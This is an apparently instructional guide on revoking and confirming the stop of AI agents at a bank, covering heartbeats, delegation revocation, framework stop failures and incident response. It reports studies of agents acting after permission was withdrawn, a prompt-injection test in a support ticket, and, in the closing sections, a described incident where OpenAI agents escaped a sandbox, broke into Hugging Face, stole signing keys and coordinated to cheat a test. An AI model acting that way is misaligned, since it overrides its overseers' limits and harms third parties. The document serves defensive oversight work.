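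The design also assumes that the bank can stop the parent. If the parent is a misbehaving agent that won't shut down, it may keep sending heartbeats. It would be safer if a small program under the bank's control signed the heartbeats and the agent never had access to the key.

To the service, a network fault looks the same as a revocation. If heartbeats can't get through for 40 seconds, healthy agents stop. Deochake simulated 100 children with random message loss. When 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and at 30% they refused 1.24%. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut wrongful refusals at 10% loss to 0.01%. These results are reassuring about scattered losses, but those are easier to handle than an outage, in which every heartbeat fails at once. A second route then helps only if it doesn't share the broken part of the network.

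The bank can make the agents more tolerant by letting the parent sign some heartbeats in advance, or by having services accept older ones. Both changes lengthen the window. For example, accepting heartbeats two periods older raises the limit from 40 seconds to 60.

In Deochake's design, a parent revokes a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But every child receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get a copy from a sibling and carry on. The bank would need another method, such as a status list, to revoke one child reliably.

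Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because revocation relies on the heartbeat rather than on token expiry. This is risky during rollout, because a service that checks the token but doesn't yet check the heartbeat would accept a revoked agent for up to a day.

### When an agent has two parents

An instruction to stop a parent agent is clear when each of its sub-agents has only one parent. But suppose the sub-agent that summarises attachments for the refund agent also works for an agent that handles card disputes. If the refunds team withdraws its delegation, it is unclear whether the summariser should stop.

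Many systems treat delegation as a tree, so revoking one delegation also revokes every delegation below it. That would stop the summariser and disrupt the card disputes too. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, happens when a chain of delegation crosses into another company. If the refund agent's work also reached an outside firm's translation agent, a bank that could revoke only its own agents would leave the translation agent running without valid authority.

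Their proposal, VERA, revokes a particular delegation and works out who loses authority as a result:

agents to revoke = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, and e is the delegation that the bank withdraws. Reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "without". The system lists every agent that had authority before, removes the delegation, lists every agent that still has authority, and revokes those that appear only on the first list. The summariser keeps working because the card-disputes agent still delegates authority to it. The translator loses its authority if every path to it ran through the refund agent.

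The bank has to calculate this separately for each permission. The summariser may still read card disputes, but it should lose access to refund complaints because nobody else granted that access.

Revoking several delegations at once also needs care. If both parents withdraw together and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that the other parent still vouches for the summariser, and will revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks. Handling the withdrawals one by one left at least one agent running that should have stopped in about 21% of cases. This is most likely to matter during an incident, when staff revoke many delegations at once. The fix is to remove all the withdrawn delegations first, then calculate which agents are still authorised.

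They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in the LangGraph framework and found shared agents in 13 of them. In each of 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another parent, VERA kept the agent running and the tree method stopped it. The tree method revoked exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these figures don't show how common shared agents are in practice. They also examined 28 open-source LangGraph applications and found shared agents in 31 of the 47 workflows they extracted, which suggests that shared agents aren't rare.

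Under VERA, an agent keeps its authority as long as one parent vouches for it. If the bank wants an agent to work only while both teams agree, it needs a different rule. VERA is also unsuitable if the summariser itself has been compromised, because the bank must then revoke it no matter who vouches for it. VERA determines only which agents should lose authority, so the bank still needs one of the other methods to send that decision to the services. Heartbeats would need some adapting, because each heartbeat credential names a single parent and a shared agent would need a credential from each parent.

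### What Okta and GitHub offer

Commercial products are simpler than these designs, and their documentation shows some gaps that a buyer could easily miss. Okta describes a "kill switch" in its product for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. After that, the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately. If nobody revokes them, the refund agent could keep paying refunds for another hour.

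In August 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub began letting administrators revoke one type of credential, such as a user's personal access tokens, while leaving the user's SSH keys (used to log in from a particular computer) working. Previously, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, administrators had to act on all of a user's credentials together.

| | Okta for AI Agents | GitHub |
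|---|---|---|
| What staff can cut off | One agent | One type of credential, for one user or a whole organisation |
| How | Three separate steps by an administrator | A bulk action on the website or through an API |
| Existing tokens | Valid until expiry unless revoked separately | Revoked, or barred from the organisation |
| Automatic trigger | Planned, but not available when Okta wrote its undated page | A customer's own program can call the API |

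Okta's switch fits agents better because it starts from the agent's identity. But if several agents share an authorization server, disabling that server will stop all of them from getting new tokens. Okta advises customers who want a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

GitHub's controls are more convenient in an emergency, and GitHub records each use in an audit log and e-mails the affected users. However, the controls select credentials by user and type, so they suit an agent only if it has its own account. Neither company states how long a revocation takes to reach every system, so customers have to measure that themselves.

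### Speed against availability

Every method that shortens the window also makes the agent depend more on something else working.

| Method | Window at worst | Calls at two a second | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 | The agent works until its token expires |
| Five-minute token | 300 seconds | 600 | The agent stops within five minutes |
| Check on every request | Almost none | Those already past the check | All requests fail, or all tokens pass |
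| Status list, five-minute ttl | Almost 600 seconds | About 1,200 | Services use the old list until it expires |
| Pushed event | Delivery time, or the token's remaining life if the event gets lost | Varies | Services miss the revocation |
| Heartbeat | 40 seconds | 80 | Healthy sub-agents stop within 40 seconds |

Deochake argues that when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, the system should refuse requests it can't verify. This is clearly right for the refund agent's payments. If the authorization server works 99.9% of the time, it will be down for about 43 minutes a month, which will delay about 43 customers' refunds at a rate of 60 an hour. An hour of wrong refunds, however, could cost the bank $12,000. The payment service should therefore check every request with the issuer and hold the payment if it gets no answer. At 60 refunds an hour, these checks add negligible traffic.

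Five-minute tokens checked by signature are probably enough for the complaint system, because reading complaints for a few minutes after revocation does little damage unless a thief has the token. The bank should use short-lived tokens for the payment service too, because they limit how long a revoked token works even if someone has misconfigured that service's check. If both fail, a cap on the number of refunds limits the loss.

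For an agent that screens card payments for fraud, a false stop could be worse than a slow one, because the bank would have to let payments through unchecked or decline them. This agent could reasonably have a longer window and keep working through a short outage, provided that it can only flag payments, not send them.

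## Confirming that a revoked agent has stopped

A payment service can refuse every new request from a revoked agent and still pay out money that the agent requested earlier. Suppose the bank has adopted the ten-minute hold, so each refund waits in the payment service's queue before the money leaves. At 10:30 the refund agent requests $150 for complaint 4435, and two minutes later staff stop the agent.

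| Time | What happens | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | The payment service checks the token and queues $150 for 10:40 | An ordinary request |
| 10:32 | Staff disable the client secret and revoke the token | The authorization server confirms both |
| 10:33 | Staff cancel the agent's run | The harness reports "cancelled" |
| 10:34 | Staff kill the harness | The process has gone |
| 10:35 | Staff send a test request with the revoked token | The payment service refuses it |
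| 10:40 | The payment service sends the $150 | Nothing, unless somebody is watching its payments |

Everything staff saw before 10:40 was accurate. But the program that processes the queue uses the payment service's own credential and never checks the agent's token, so the roughly nine other refunds waiting at 10:32 will also go out unless someone cancels them.

The payment service could prevent this by checking the agent's authority again just before the money leaves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. The system that makes a change checks, in the same indivisible step, that a current approval covers exactly that change, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change. The service should check the grant behind the token instead of the token itself. Otherwise, a legitimate refund requested at 10:55 would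 fail at 11:05 because the agent's hourly token expires at 11:00.

Many agents run without such a check. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of LangChain and OpenHands, two popular toolkits for building agents, do not reread an approval when the tool runs. In one test, agents fixed a bug and published the result after the owner silently withdrew permission. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic published to the live system in all twelve runs. When it also checked the permission, none published there, and in eleven of twelve runs they published to a test area they were still allowed to use.

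Telling the agent about the revocation helps, but how much depends on the model. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unauthorized changes in 30 of 36 runs without a notice and in none with one. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still made them in 15 of 36 runs with a notice, mostly because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

### Work that outlives the agent

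An agent's work can also continue outside queues after revocation. The agent may have scheduled a letter to a customer, which the scheduler will send using its own login. A sub-agent may hold a token that the authorization server issued before the revocation. Many card payments have two steps, an authorization that reserves the money and a capture that collects it, so a revoked agent can leave behind a reservation that another program later captures.

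In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang explain that the usual signals prove little about whether an agent has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a system accepted the request or tried to act on it. A dead process shows only that one process ended, and a revoked token shows only that its issuer no longer honours it. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, both define cancellation as a request that the other side may be too late to carry out.

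Whether a cancelled job stops often depends on its own code. *Nexus* (2026), a design for running agents across cloud servers and devices, includes an experiment with a job that wrote one record at each of twelve stages. The researchers cancelled it after the third stage. Versions that checked for cancellation before each write stopped there, while those without the check wrote all twelve records, eight or nine of them after the system had answered the cancellation request.

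A harness can also report a stop that has not happened. When a user pressed stop, the harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* immediately reported "aborted before completion" but left the command running. In all three trials, the command finished its work and the harness then exited with code 0, which normally means success. The harness should have killed the command and any processes it had started, or recorded that the command was still running.

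Cancelling everything in the queues does not stop other agents from acting on what a faulty agent has already told them. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents in which one produced bad output and others read it before an alarm went off. Of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented at that point, the agents had issued only one. In a smart-home test, a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule. When the schedule was blocked after the assistant had read it, the assistant still sent a lamp 13 more wrong commands, the same number as with no intervention.

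If the refund agent had given the card-disputes agent a false note about a customer, revoking the refund agent's token would not stop the disputes agent from acting on it. Zhan and colleagues record which agent read what, trace where the bad output went, and block only the actions it could have influenced. The bank can do a similar trace by following the "caused by" pointers in its event log.

New agents can also continue what stopped agents were doing. Zhan and colleagues describe an example from the July incident that alarmed US banks. OpenAI's agents had turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Confirming that the original agents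 had stopped would not have revealed the new ones, which had the same access.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build a harness with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small programs without a language model, so that any failure came from the framework. Khan checked four guarantees that an operator would reasonably expect.

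| Control | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | While a run waits for a decision, none of its controlled actions happens | Failed in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | Failed in the same five |
| Resuming | Each action happens at most once | Failed in both versions of LangGraph; held in the three others tested |
| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing more happens once the caller learns of the stop | Failed in at least one test in all six |

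CrewAI is missing from the approval results because it asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run.

The approval failure occurs when an agent does several things at once. Suppose the model requests a $900 refund, which needs a clerk's approval, and at the same time requests an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund branch, but the other branch sends the e-mail before the clerk decides. If the clerk then rejects the refund, the customer has already been promised the money. Even an immediate rejection would not stop the e-mail, because the framework finishes the whole step before it accepts a decision.

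Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that could run in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 actions due in later steps did. A developer using LangGraph could therefore avoid the problem by giving every approval its own step, though the workflow would run somewhat slower.

Whether cancellation worked depended on implementation details that an operator would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, an asynchronous tool stopped cleanly, but a tool running on a separate thread kept running after the framework had reported the cancellation. In JavaScript, asynchronous tools also kept running. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is a better design because the developer learns of the problem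 before the agent runs.

#### How often live models triggered the failure

Next, Khan connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce the failure. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action went ahead while the run was waiting for approval.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
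| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The framework let the controlled action through whenever a model requested it alongside another tool call. The differences between the models therefore come from how often they combine requests, and DeepSeek's model made its requests one at a time.

The models did not trigger this failure on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers with customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models sent 71 batches of tool calls that included a controlled action, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup, the combination Khan had been measuring. The models usually gathered information first and then acted.

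This is reassuring about everyday use, but a bank shouldn't rely on it. In 9 of its 52 such batches, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together, which is arguably worse. On jobs that naturally involve two actions, such as merging code and announcing the merge, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Many of these models are also old, and a bank that switches to a newer one can't assume it will behave the same way. An attacker can influence this behavior too. When Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket to pay a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with other calls in 95 of 100 runs.

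### An external gate for every effect

Khan repaired these failures with SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Each tool must ask the gate for permission immediately before it acts. The request names the run, a key for the action, and whether the action needs approval, and the gate checks it in a fixed order:

1. If staff have cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
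3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until an authorized person decides. Otherwise it releases the action.

The framework's branches can still race each other, but the gate now refuses or holds actions from the branch that gets ahead. No controlled action happened during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. In a further 20 customer service tasks with immediate approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of about 1 millisecond.

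The gate's position matters as much as its rules. If the payment service checked with the gate when it accepted the $150 refund at 10:30, the gate would release the payment because nobody had cancelled the run yet. To stop the payment, the service must check at 10:40, when the money is about to leave and the run is on the cancelled list. The refund agent's existing gateway checks calls on their way into the payment service, so it can't stop payments already in the queue.

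Khan's gate gives full protection only if every action passes through it, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act without the gate's approval. Searching the code finds some of these tools but misses calls inside other libraries. Khan therefore also used operating system rules that let a tool's process reach only the gate over the network. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, and somebody will notice. Tools that act through shared files need separate restrictions, because network rules don't affect them. Any tool must also be built not to act when it can't reach the gate.

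Cancellation in Khan's design applies to one run. If the harness restarts complaint 4435 under a new run number, the gate treats it as new work, and the gate's protection against repeats doesn't carry over. The bank still has to revoke the agent's credentials to prevent new runs. The payment service's check for repeated keys would catch a second payment for the same complaint if the new run used the same key.

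For two-step card payments, Khan recommends treating the authorization and the capture as separate actions, each with its own key. If staff approve the authorization and then refuse the capture, the gate can't undo the authorization, so the customer's money stays reserved until the hold expires or somebody releases it.

Reservations within the bank's own controls can also delay revocation. When one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation for one exact payment. The payment service can still use that reservation after staff withdraw the approval. If a reservation lasts 60 seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within one second, the payment could happen up to 62 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. Immediate revocation requires reservations that staff can cancel, or a single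 step that involves both services.

### Six stages between the order and the result

A large bank may have many gateways, and a revocation can reach some but miss others. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages, C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed message about it |
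| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and saved the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

Their rule for declaring a revocation complete is:

complete = C0 and, for every gateway, C4 and C5

The records from stages C1 to C3 show that a revocation is progressing, but they can't show that it is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang prove this by comparing two cases with identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway then starts refusing the agent. In the other, the receiving system fails to pass the message to one gateway, which goes on accepting calls. Anyone who looks only at these records has to give the same answer in both cases, and "complete" would be wrong in the second.

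They then created this fault on 16 cloud servers. Eight gateways controlled access to a file service and a database, and two receiving systems each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. A firewall rule cut one receiving system off from its four gateways and left every other connection working. That system acknowledged and saved the revocation. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 were assigned to its gateways, which accepted them all, and each of those calls created a file or a database row. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways received the revocation and refused all further calls.

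The test gave the same result in all 60 repetitions, 30 on each of two separately built sets of servers. This isn't surprising, because the researchers chose in advance which gateways to cut off and which calls each gateway would receive. The figure of 112 depends on those choices, so it isn't a failure rate for real systems. The experiment shows the effect of a break at this point but doesn't measure how often such breaks happen.

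#### What an agent does with access it should have lost

A list of calls prepared in advance can't show how an agent would respond to revocation, so Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested an existing benchmark agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model. They revoked its access after its first tool call and let it choose what to do next. They ran each condition 20 times.

| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation saved but not passed on |
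|---|---|---|
| Later calls by the agent | 31 | 344 |
| Calls accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Files or database records changed | 0 | 145 |

The agent usually gave up after a few refusals, but it kept working as long as its calls succeeded. It completed only 4 of 60 tasks correctly across the whole experiment. Most of the 145 changes were therefore part of failed tasks, but a bank would still have to clean them up.

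Receipts from the gateways are better evidence than an acknowledged message, though a gateway can send one and still let a call through. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared three rules on eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Accepting a saved message as proof led to seven false reports of completion, and accepting the gateways' receipts led to five. Their own monitor, which also required direct evidence from the file service and database, made no false reports. They wrote both the cases and the monitor, so the perfect score means little, but the five errors show what receipts can miss. For example, a late receipt can make a revocation look complete after a forbidden payment has already gone out. The monitor keeps reporting such a violation whatever arrives later.

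A backup delivery route does not automatically reach a gateway that missed the revocation. In one test, the sender counted the revocation as delivered once the receiving system acknowledged it, so it had nothing left to resend. The bank should resend the revocation when a gateway's receipt is missing, even if the earlier delivery succeeded.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The six stages follow one revocation through a known set of gateways. They do not account for a job that one system handed to another before the gateways started refusing requests. Zhu and Wang address this with "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, such as the refunds manager's permission for the agent to operate. Quiescence means that the grant can no longer cause a new effect by any route.

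The procedure begins by retiring the grant. In one step, a central ledger records that the grant has ended and that nobody may issue or extend permissions under it. The same step finalizes the list of systems to check and the list of jobs that one system has sent to another. Retiring the grant doesn't yet block an agent that already has permission, because the other systems haven't yet acted on the change.

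Each receiving system then installs a barrier that rejects any new effect under the retired grant. Requests will arrive while the systems install their barriers, and their clocks may disagree, so each system uses the order of its own log to decide whether it accepted a request before its barrier. It issues a receipt for every effect it accepted before the barrier, so that the bank can account for those payments, and rejects the rest.

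Finally, the procedure accounts for work in transit. Suppose the complaint system reports that its outgoing queue is empty, having just sent a refund job to the payment service. The payment service reports an empty queue too, because the job has not arrived. Both reports are true, yet a refund is on its way. To prevent this mistake, every job gets a unique number, and the lists have to match:

jobs listed when the grant ended = jobs sent = jobs with a final outcome

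A final outcome means a listed system accepted the job, a barrier rejected it, or an enforced time limit expired. A system that accepted the job then has to account for it in turn. Comparing totals would be unsafe because one lost job and one duplicate would leave the total correct.

The result is one of three answers, which Zhu and Wang call quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate.

| Answer | When it applies | For complaint 4435 |
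|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed system has a barrier, and every piece of work has an accepted outcome | The payment service has blocked the grant and confirmed that it cancelled the $150 |
| Not stopped | Somebody has found work that can still take effect, or an effect after a barrier | The $150 is still in the queue |
| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The payment service won't show what is in its queue |

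If staff find open work, the answer is "not stopped" even when other evidence is missing. Nobody may change "cannot tell" to "stopped" just because time has passed without an answer. A network failure can therefore leave the bank waiting indefinitely, though the bank can keep the agent blocked in the meantime.

An agent can count as stopped even if the customer already has money that the bank should not have paid and some of the agent's processes are still running. As under VERA, the shared sub-agent that summarises attachments may keep working for the card-disputes team, but its existing work must be explicitly moved to that team's grant, with the same task and no wider permissions. Otherwise, a job that began under the retired grant could continue merely because another team also uses the sub-agent.

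#### Tests on a local ledger

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases, and all gave the expected result. In some cases, a separate process had scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the controller did | Late effects that got through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the grant but installed no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the grant and installed a barrier | 0 of 2 |
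| Did both, then restarted the ledger | 0 of 1 |
| Did both while another process had an outdated copy of the ledger | 0 of 1 |

The scheduled effect was the same throughout the comparison, so the barrier must have made the difference. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recalculated the hashes to make the records look intact.

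However, everything ran on one local test system with no real payment service, message queue or authorization server, and the effects were entries in a file. The results support the logic of the design, but they don't show that a bank's suppliers could provide the evidence the design needs. Many probably can't yet, and for their systems the answer to whether a revoked agent has stopped will often be "cannot tell".

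The design also relies on a complete list of systems. Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never wrongly answers "stopped", but only on the assumption that every route to an effect passes through a listed system. The procedure reports a gap when a listed system provides no evidence, but it can't look for evidence from a system the bank forgot to list, so it may declare that the agent has stopped while that system is still sending payments. The bank should therefore compare its list with network records of the systems the agent has actually contacted.

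### Checks for an operator, in order

Staff can ask the same questions by hand, even if none of the bank's systems supports the full procedure. For the refund agent, they should work through these checks:

1. Try to obtain a new access token with the agent's client secret. The authorization server should refuse. If it issues one, nothing further down the list can be relied on yet.
2. List every system that accepts the agent's credentials, together with its sub-agents and every queue, scheduler or other program that could be holding its work. Include a system if there is any doubt.
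3. Send a harmless request with the revoked token to every copy of every gateway and service on the list, such as a request to read a test complaint. One refusal proves little when eight servers share the same address.
4. Search the queues and schedules for anything that the agent or its sub-agents started, including card payments that somebody has authorized but not captured. Cancel each item and get confirmation from the system that holds it. If staff decide to let a legitimate refund go ahead, they should record who approved it.
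5. Match every payment request in the event log to a final outcome in the payment service's own records. A request without one means that the answer is still "cannot tell".
6. Watch the payment service's records for at least the revocation window plus the longest delay in its queue. If the service checks every request with the issuer, the last refund it accepted before 10:32 will leave the queue by 10:42. If it relies on five-minute tokens instead, it could accept a refund at 10:37 and pay it at 10:47. Jobs scheduled for 2 a.m. need another look after 2 a.m.
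7. Record the answer as "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", with the systems checked, the period watched and the evidence from each. If a payment appears that nobody has accounted for, change the answer to "not stopped" and return to the second check, because the list is probably missing something.

The bank can test these checks before it needs them. It could have the agent queue a $1 refund to a test account, revoke the agent's credentials, and see whether staff who don't know about the refund find it before the money leaves.

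## Responding to an incident, step by step

Suppose one Monday the bank has a large backlog of complaints. To clear the backlog, it runs 40 copies of the refund agent and waives the hourly limit on refunds for the day. Each copy makes three tool calls per refund and pays 60 refunds an hour, so together they make 7,200 calls an hour, or two a second. At 09:00 an employee loads the wrong file into the complaint queue. The file holds complaints the bank settled last year, but they now have new numbers, so neither the policy tool nor the payment service's check for repeated keys detects the duplicates. The agent starts paying every customer in the file a second $80.

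A monitoring rule raises an alarm at 09:06, and the on-call operator orders a stop at 09:10. The total damage depends on the ten minutes before that order plus the revocation window.

| | 40-second window | One-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Calls before the order | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Calls after the order | 80 | 7,200 |
| All calls | 1,280 | 8,400 |
| Duplicate refunds requested | About 427 | 2,800 |
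| Money requested | About $34,000 | $224,000 |

If the alarm had come after two days instead of six minutes, the agent would have made 345,600 calls. A one-hour window would add only about 2%, so a bank that detects faults that late should improve its monitoring first. The limit that the bank waived would have helped even more. With a limit of 80 refunds an hour, the payment service would have started rejecting requests at 09:02, after $6,400 in refunds.

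### The ten steps

| Step | Choice | On Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the alarm | Real, false or unclear | Real: two customers had the same refund last year |
| 2. Suspend or revoke | Revoke if anyone may have copied a credential | Suspend |
| 3. Set the scope | One copy, one agent or a whole class of credentials | All 40 copies |
| 4. Block queued work | The agent's items or the whole queue | The agent's payments, at 09:13 |
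| 5. Check that effects have ended | Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell | Stopped, at 09:21 |
| 6. List the effects | How far back to search | 427 requests since 09:00 |
| 7. Compensate | Cancel, recover or write off | Cancel 307 payments, write to 120 customers |
| 8. Fix the cause | The data, the agent or its limits | Remove the file, restore the limit |
| 9. Reissue credentials | All at once or gradually | One copy first, at 14:00 |
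| 10. Report | Whom to tell, and by when | Compliance staff decide that morning |

Different people should do steps 2 and 4 at the same time, because payments already in the queue don't depend on the agent's credentials.

### Who may order a stop

The operator on call should be able to act alone to stop the agent at any hour, without first finding out what is wrong. On Monday the operator confirms the alarm in four minutes by looking up two refunds in the payment service's own records.

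A quick check won't always settle the matter, so the bank needs a time limit. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to resolve an alert, but that would be too long here, since the 40 copies could request 1,200 refunds worth $96,000 in that time. Five minutes would be more sensible. If nobody has answered the alarm by then, software should suspend the agent.

Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Pausing the backlog for an hour does the bank very little harm, because those customers have already been waiting for days. Managers should make clear that nobody will get into trouble for a false stop, or operators will start asking for permission first.

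Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The refunds manager and someone from the security team should both approve the restart, and the log should record their names.

Meanwhile, clerks take over the urgent complaints and leave the backlog for later. If each complaint takes a clerk three minutes, three clerks can handle the usual 60 an hour. The clerks need their own logins and a list of complaints that excludes the wrong file, or they will pay the same duplicates by hand.

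### Suspending or revoking, and how much to cut

A suspension blocks a credential until staff lift it. It suits a fault like Monday's, where nobody has stolen anything and the agent will probably be running again the same day. It also suits an alarm that staff can't yet explain, because they can lift the suspension if the alarm proves false.

If somebody may have copied a credential, staff should revoke it rather than suspend it, because lifting a suspension would restore access for anyone who copied it as well as for the agent. Staff who start with a suspension can still revoke the credential once they learn more.

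A suspension doesn't take effect any faster than a revocation, because it has to reach the same services. Some systems don't support suspension, and staff need to know that before an incident. A suspension that ends automatically after an hour is dangerous because the agent would go back to the wrong file if nobody had removed that file by then.

The scope of a suspension or revocation depends on what the suspect credentials have in common. If one copy of the agent is faulty, the operator suspends only that copy's token. On Monday all 40 copies read the same queue, so the operator suspends the identity they share. If a thief got into the vault, staff have to revoke every credential in it, even those nobody has misused yet.

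A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token, because the thief can use it to make new tokens that look genuine. Revoking tokens one at a time won't stop the thief, so the bank has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one. This cuts off every agent whose token the old key signed. Staff will be reluctant to do that at a busy time, so the bank should decide in advance who can order it.

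### Holding the queue and counting the damage

On Monday, the ten-minute hold on payments matters more than the revocation window. The agent requests its first duplicate payment just after 09:00, so almost no money has left the bank when the operator orders the stop at 09:10. But a colleague doesn't hold the queue until 09:13. In those three minutes, 120 payments worth $9,600 go out, or $3,200 per minute of delay.

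The colleague holds only payments that carry the refund agent's grant identifier, so the clerks' payments continue. If the payment service couldn't separate the two, holding the whole queue for a few minutes would be better.

The last payment request arrives at 09:10:40. Staff watch the payment service's records until 09:21, by which time that request would have left the queue if the hold had missed it. They also go through the other checks for work that can continue after an agent stops, and only then record the answer as "stopped".

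Next, they list every payment the agent requested from 09:00 onward and compare the list with the payment service's. They find that 120 payments were sent and 307 were held. They start from 09:00 because the earliest bad event, the loading of the file, happened then. Starting from the alarm would miss six minutes of duplicates.

The bank can cancel the 307 held payments by itself. The other 120 customers already have the money. The bank could ask for it back, or let them keep it because chasing $80 from each customer may cost more than it recovers. Either way, it should write to them before they ask what the payment was for.

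To fix the cause, the bank removes the wrong file, restores the hourly limit, and has the policy tool compare the customer, fee and date with earlier refunds, not just the complaint number. Staff then run the agent on part of the wrong file with a simulated payment service to check that it refuses every complaint.

At 14:00, one copy of the agent resumes with a new token capped at 50 refunds. If those refunds look right, the other copies resume too. The old tokens had probably not leaked, but replacing them takes almost no effort and makes new calls easy to tell from old ones in the log.

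### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July incident that alarmed US banks tested both controls much harder than a wrong file would. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents took over the internal server that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly by using credentials that users had left exposed, to find a way to cheat on the test.

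| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the staff on call advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face; they also steal the key that signs administrator tokens for OpenAI's package server |
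| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Other agents find leftover key material and make themselves a new administrator token; OpenAI begins to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learns that two of them no longer work |

#### Why revoking credentials on 5 July was not enough

On 27 June the alarm worked, and staff correctly traced it to the test. They then let the run continue, and the agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. Nobody ordered the access revoked, so a faster revocation method would not have helped.

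On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, saved a copy of the server's storage, rebuilt the server, stopped giving new runs a shared login and blocked the flaw the agents had used. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, dates the revocation to 4 July, the day of the outage. These steps did not change what the agents were trying to do. The new runs used models with the same habits, many of their tasks were impossible to solve honestly, and the server had other flaws.

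OpenAI says that the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board on the server. They had treated the outage as a break-in to one server. At the bank, this would be like giving the refund agent a new token while the wrong file was still in the queue.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model stole a signing key. They found it, along with code for making tokens with it, in a part of the server that anyone inside could read without logging in. They could make a new administrator token whenever they needed one, so revoking a single token would not have kept them out.

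OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At two calls a second, that delay would allow about 40,000 calls. The report doesn't break down how staff spent the time. They were investigating, but they could have paused the runs while they did so.

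The stop took days. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories on the server the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. Six days later, OpenAI found another version still running with little traffic. Stopping everything of one kind is hard without a complete list, and OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task.

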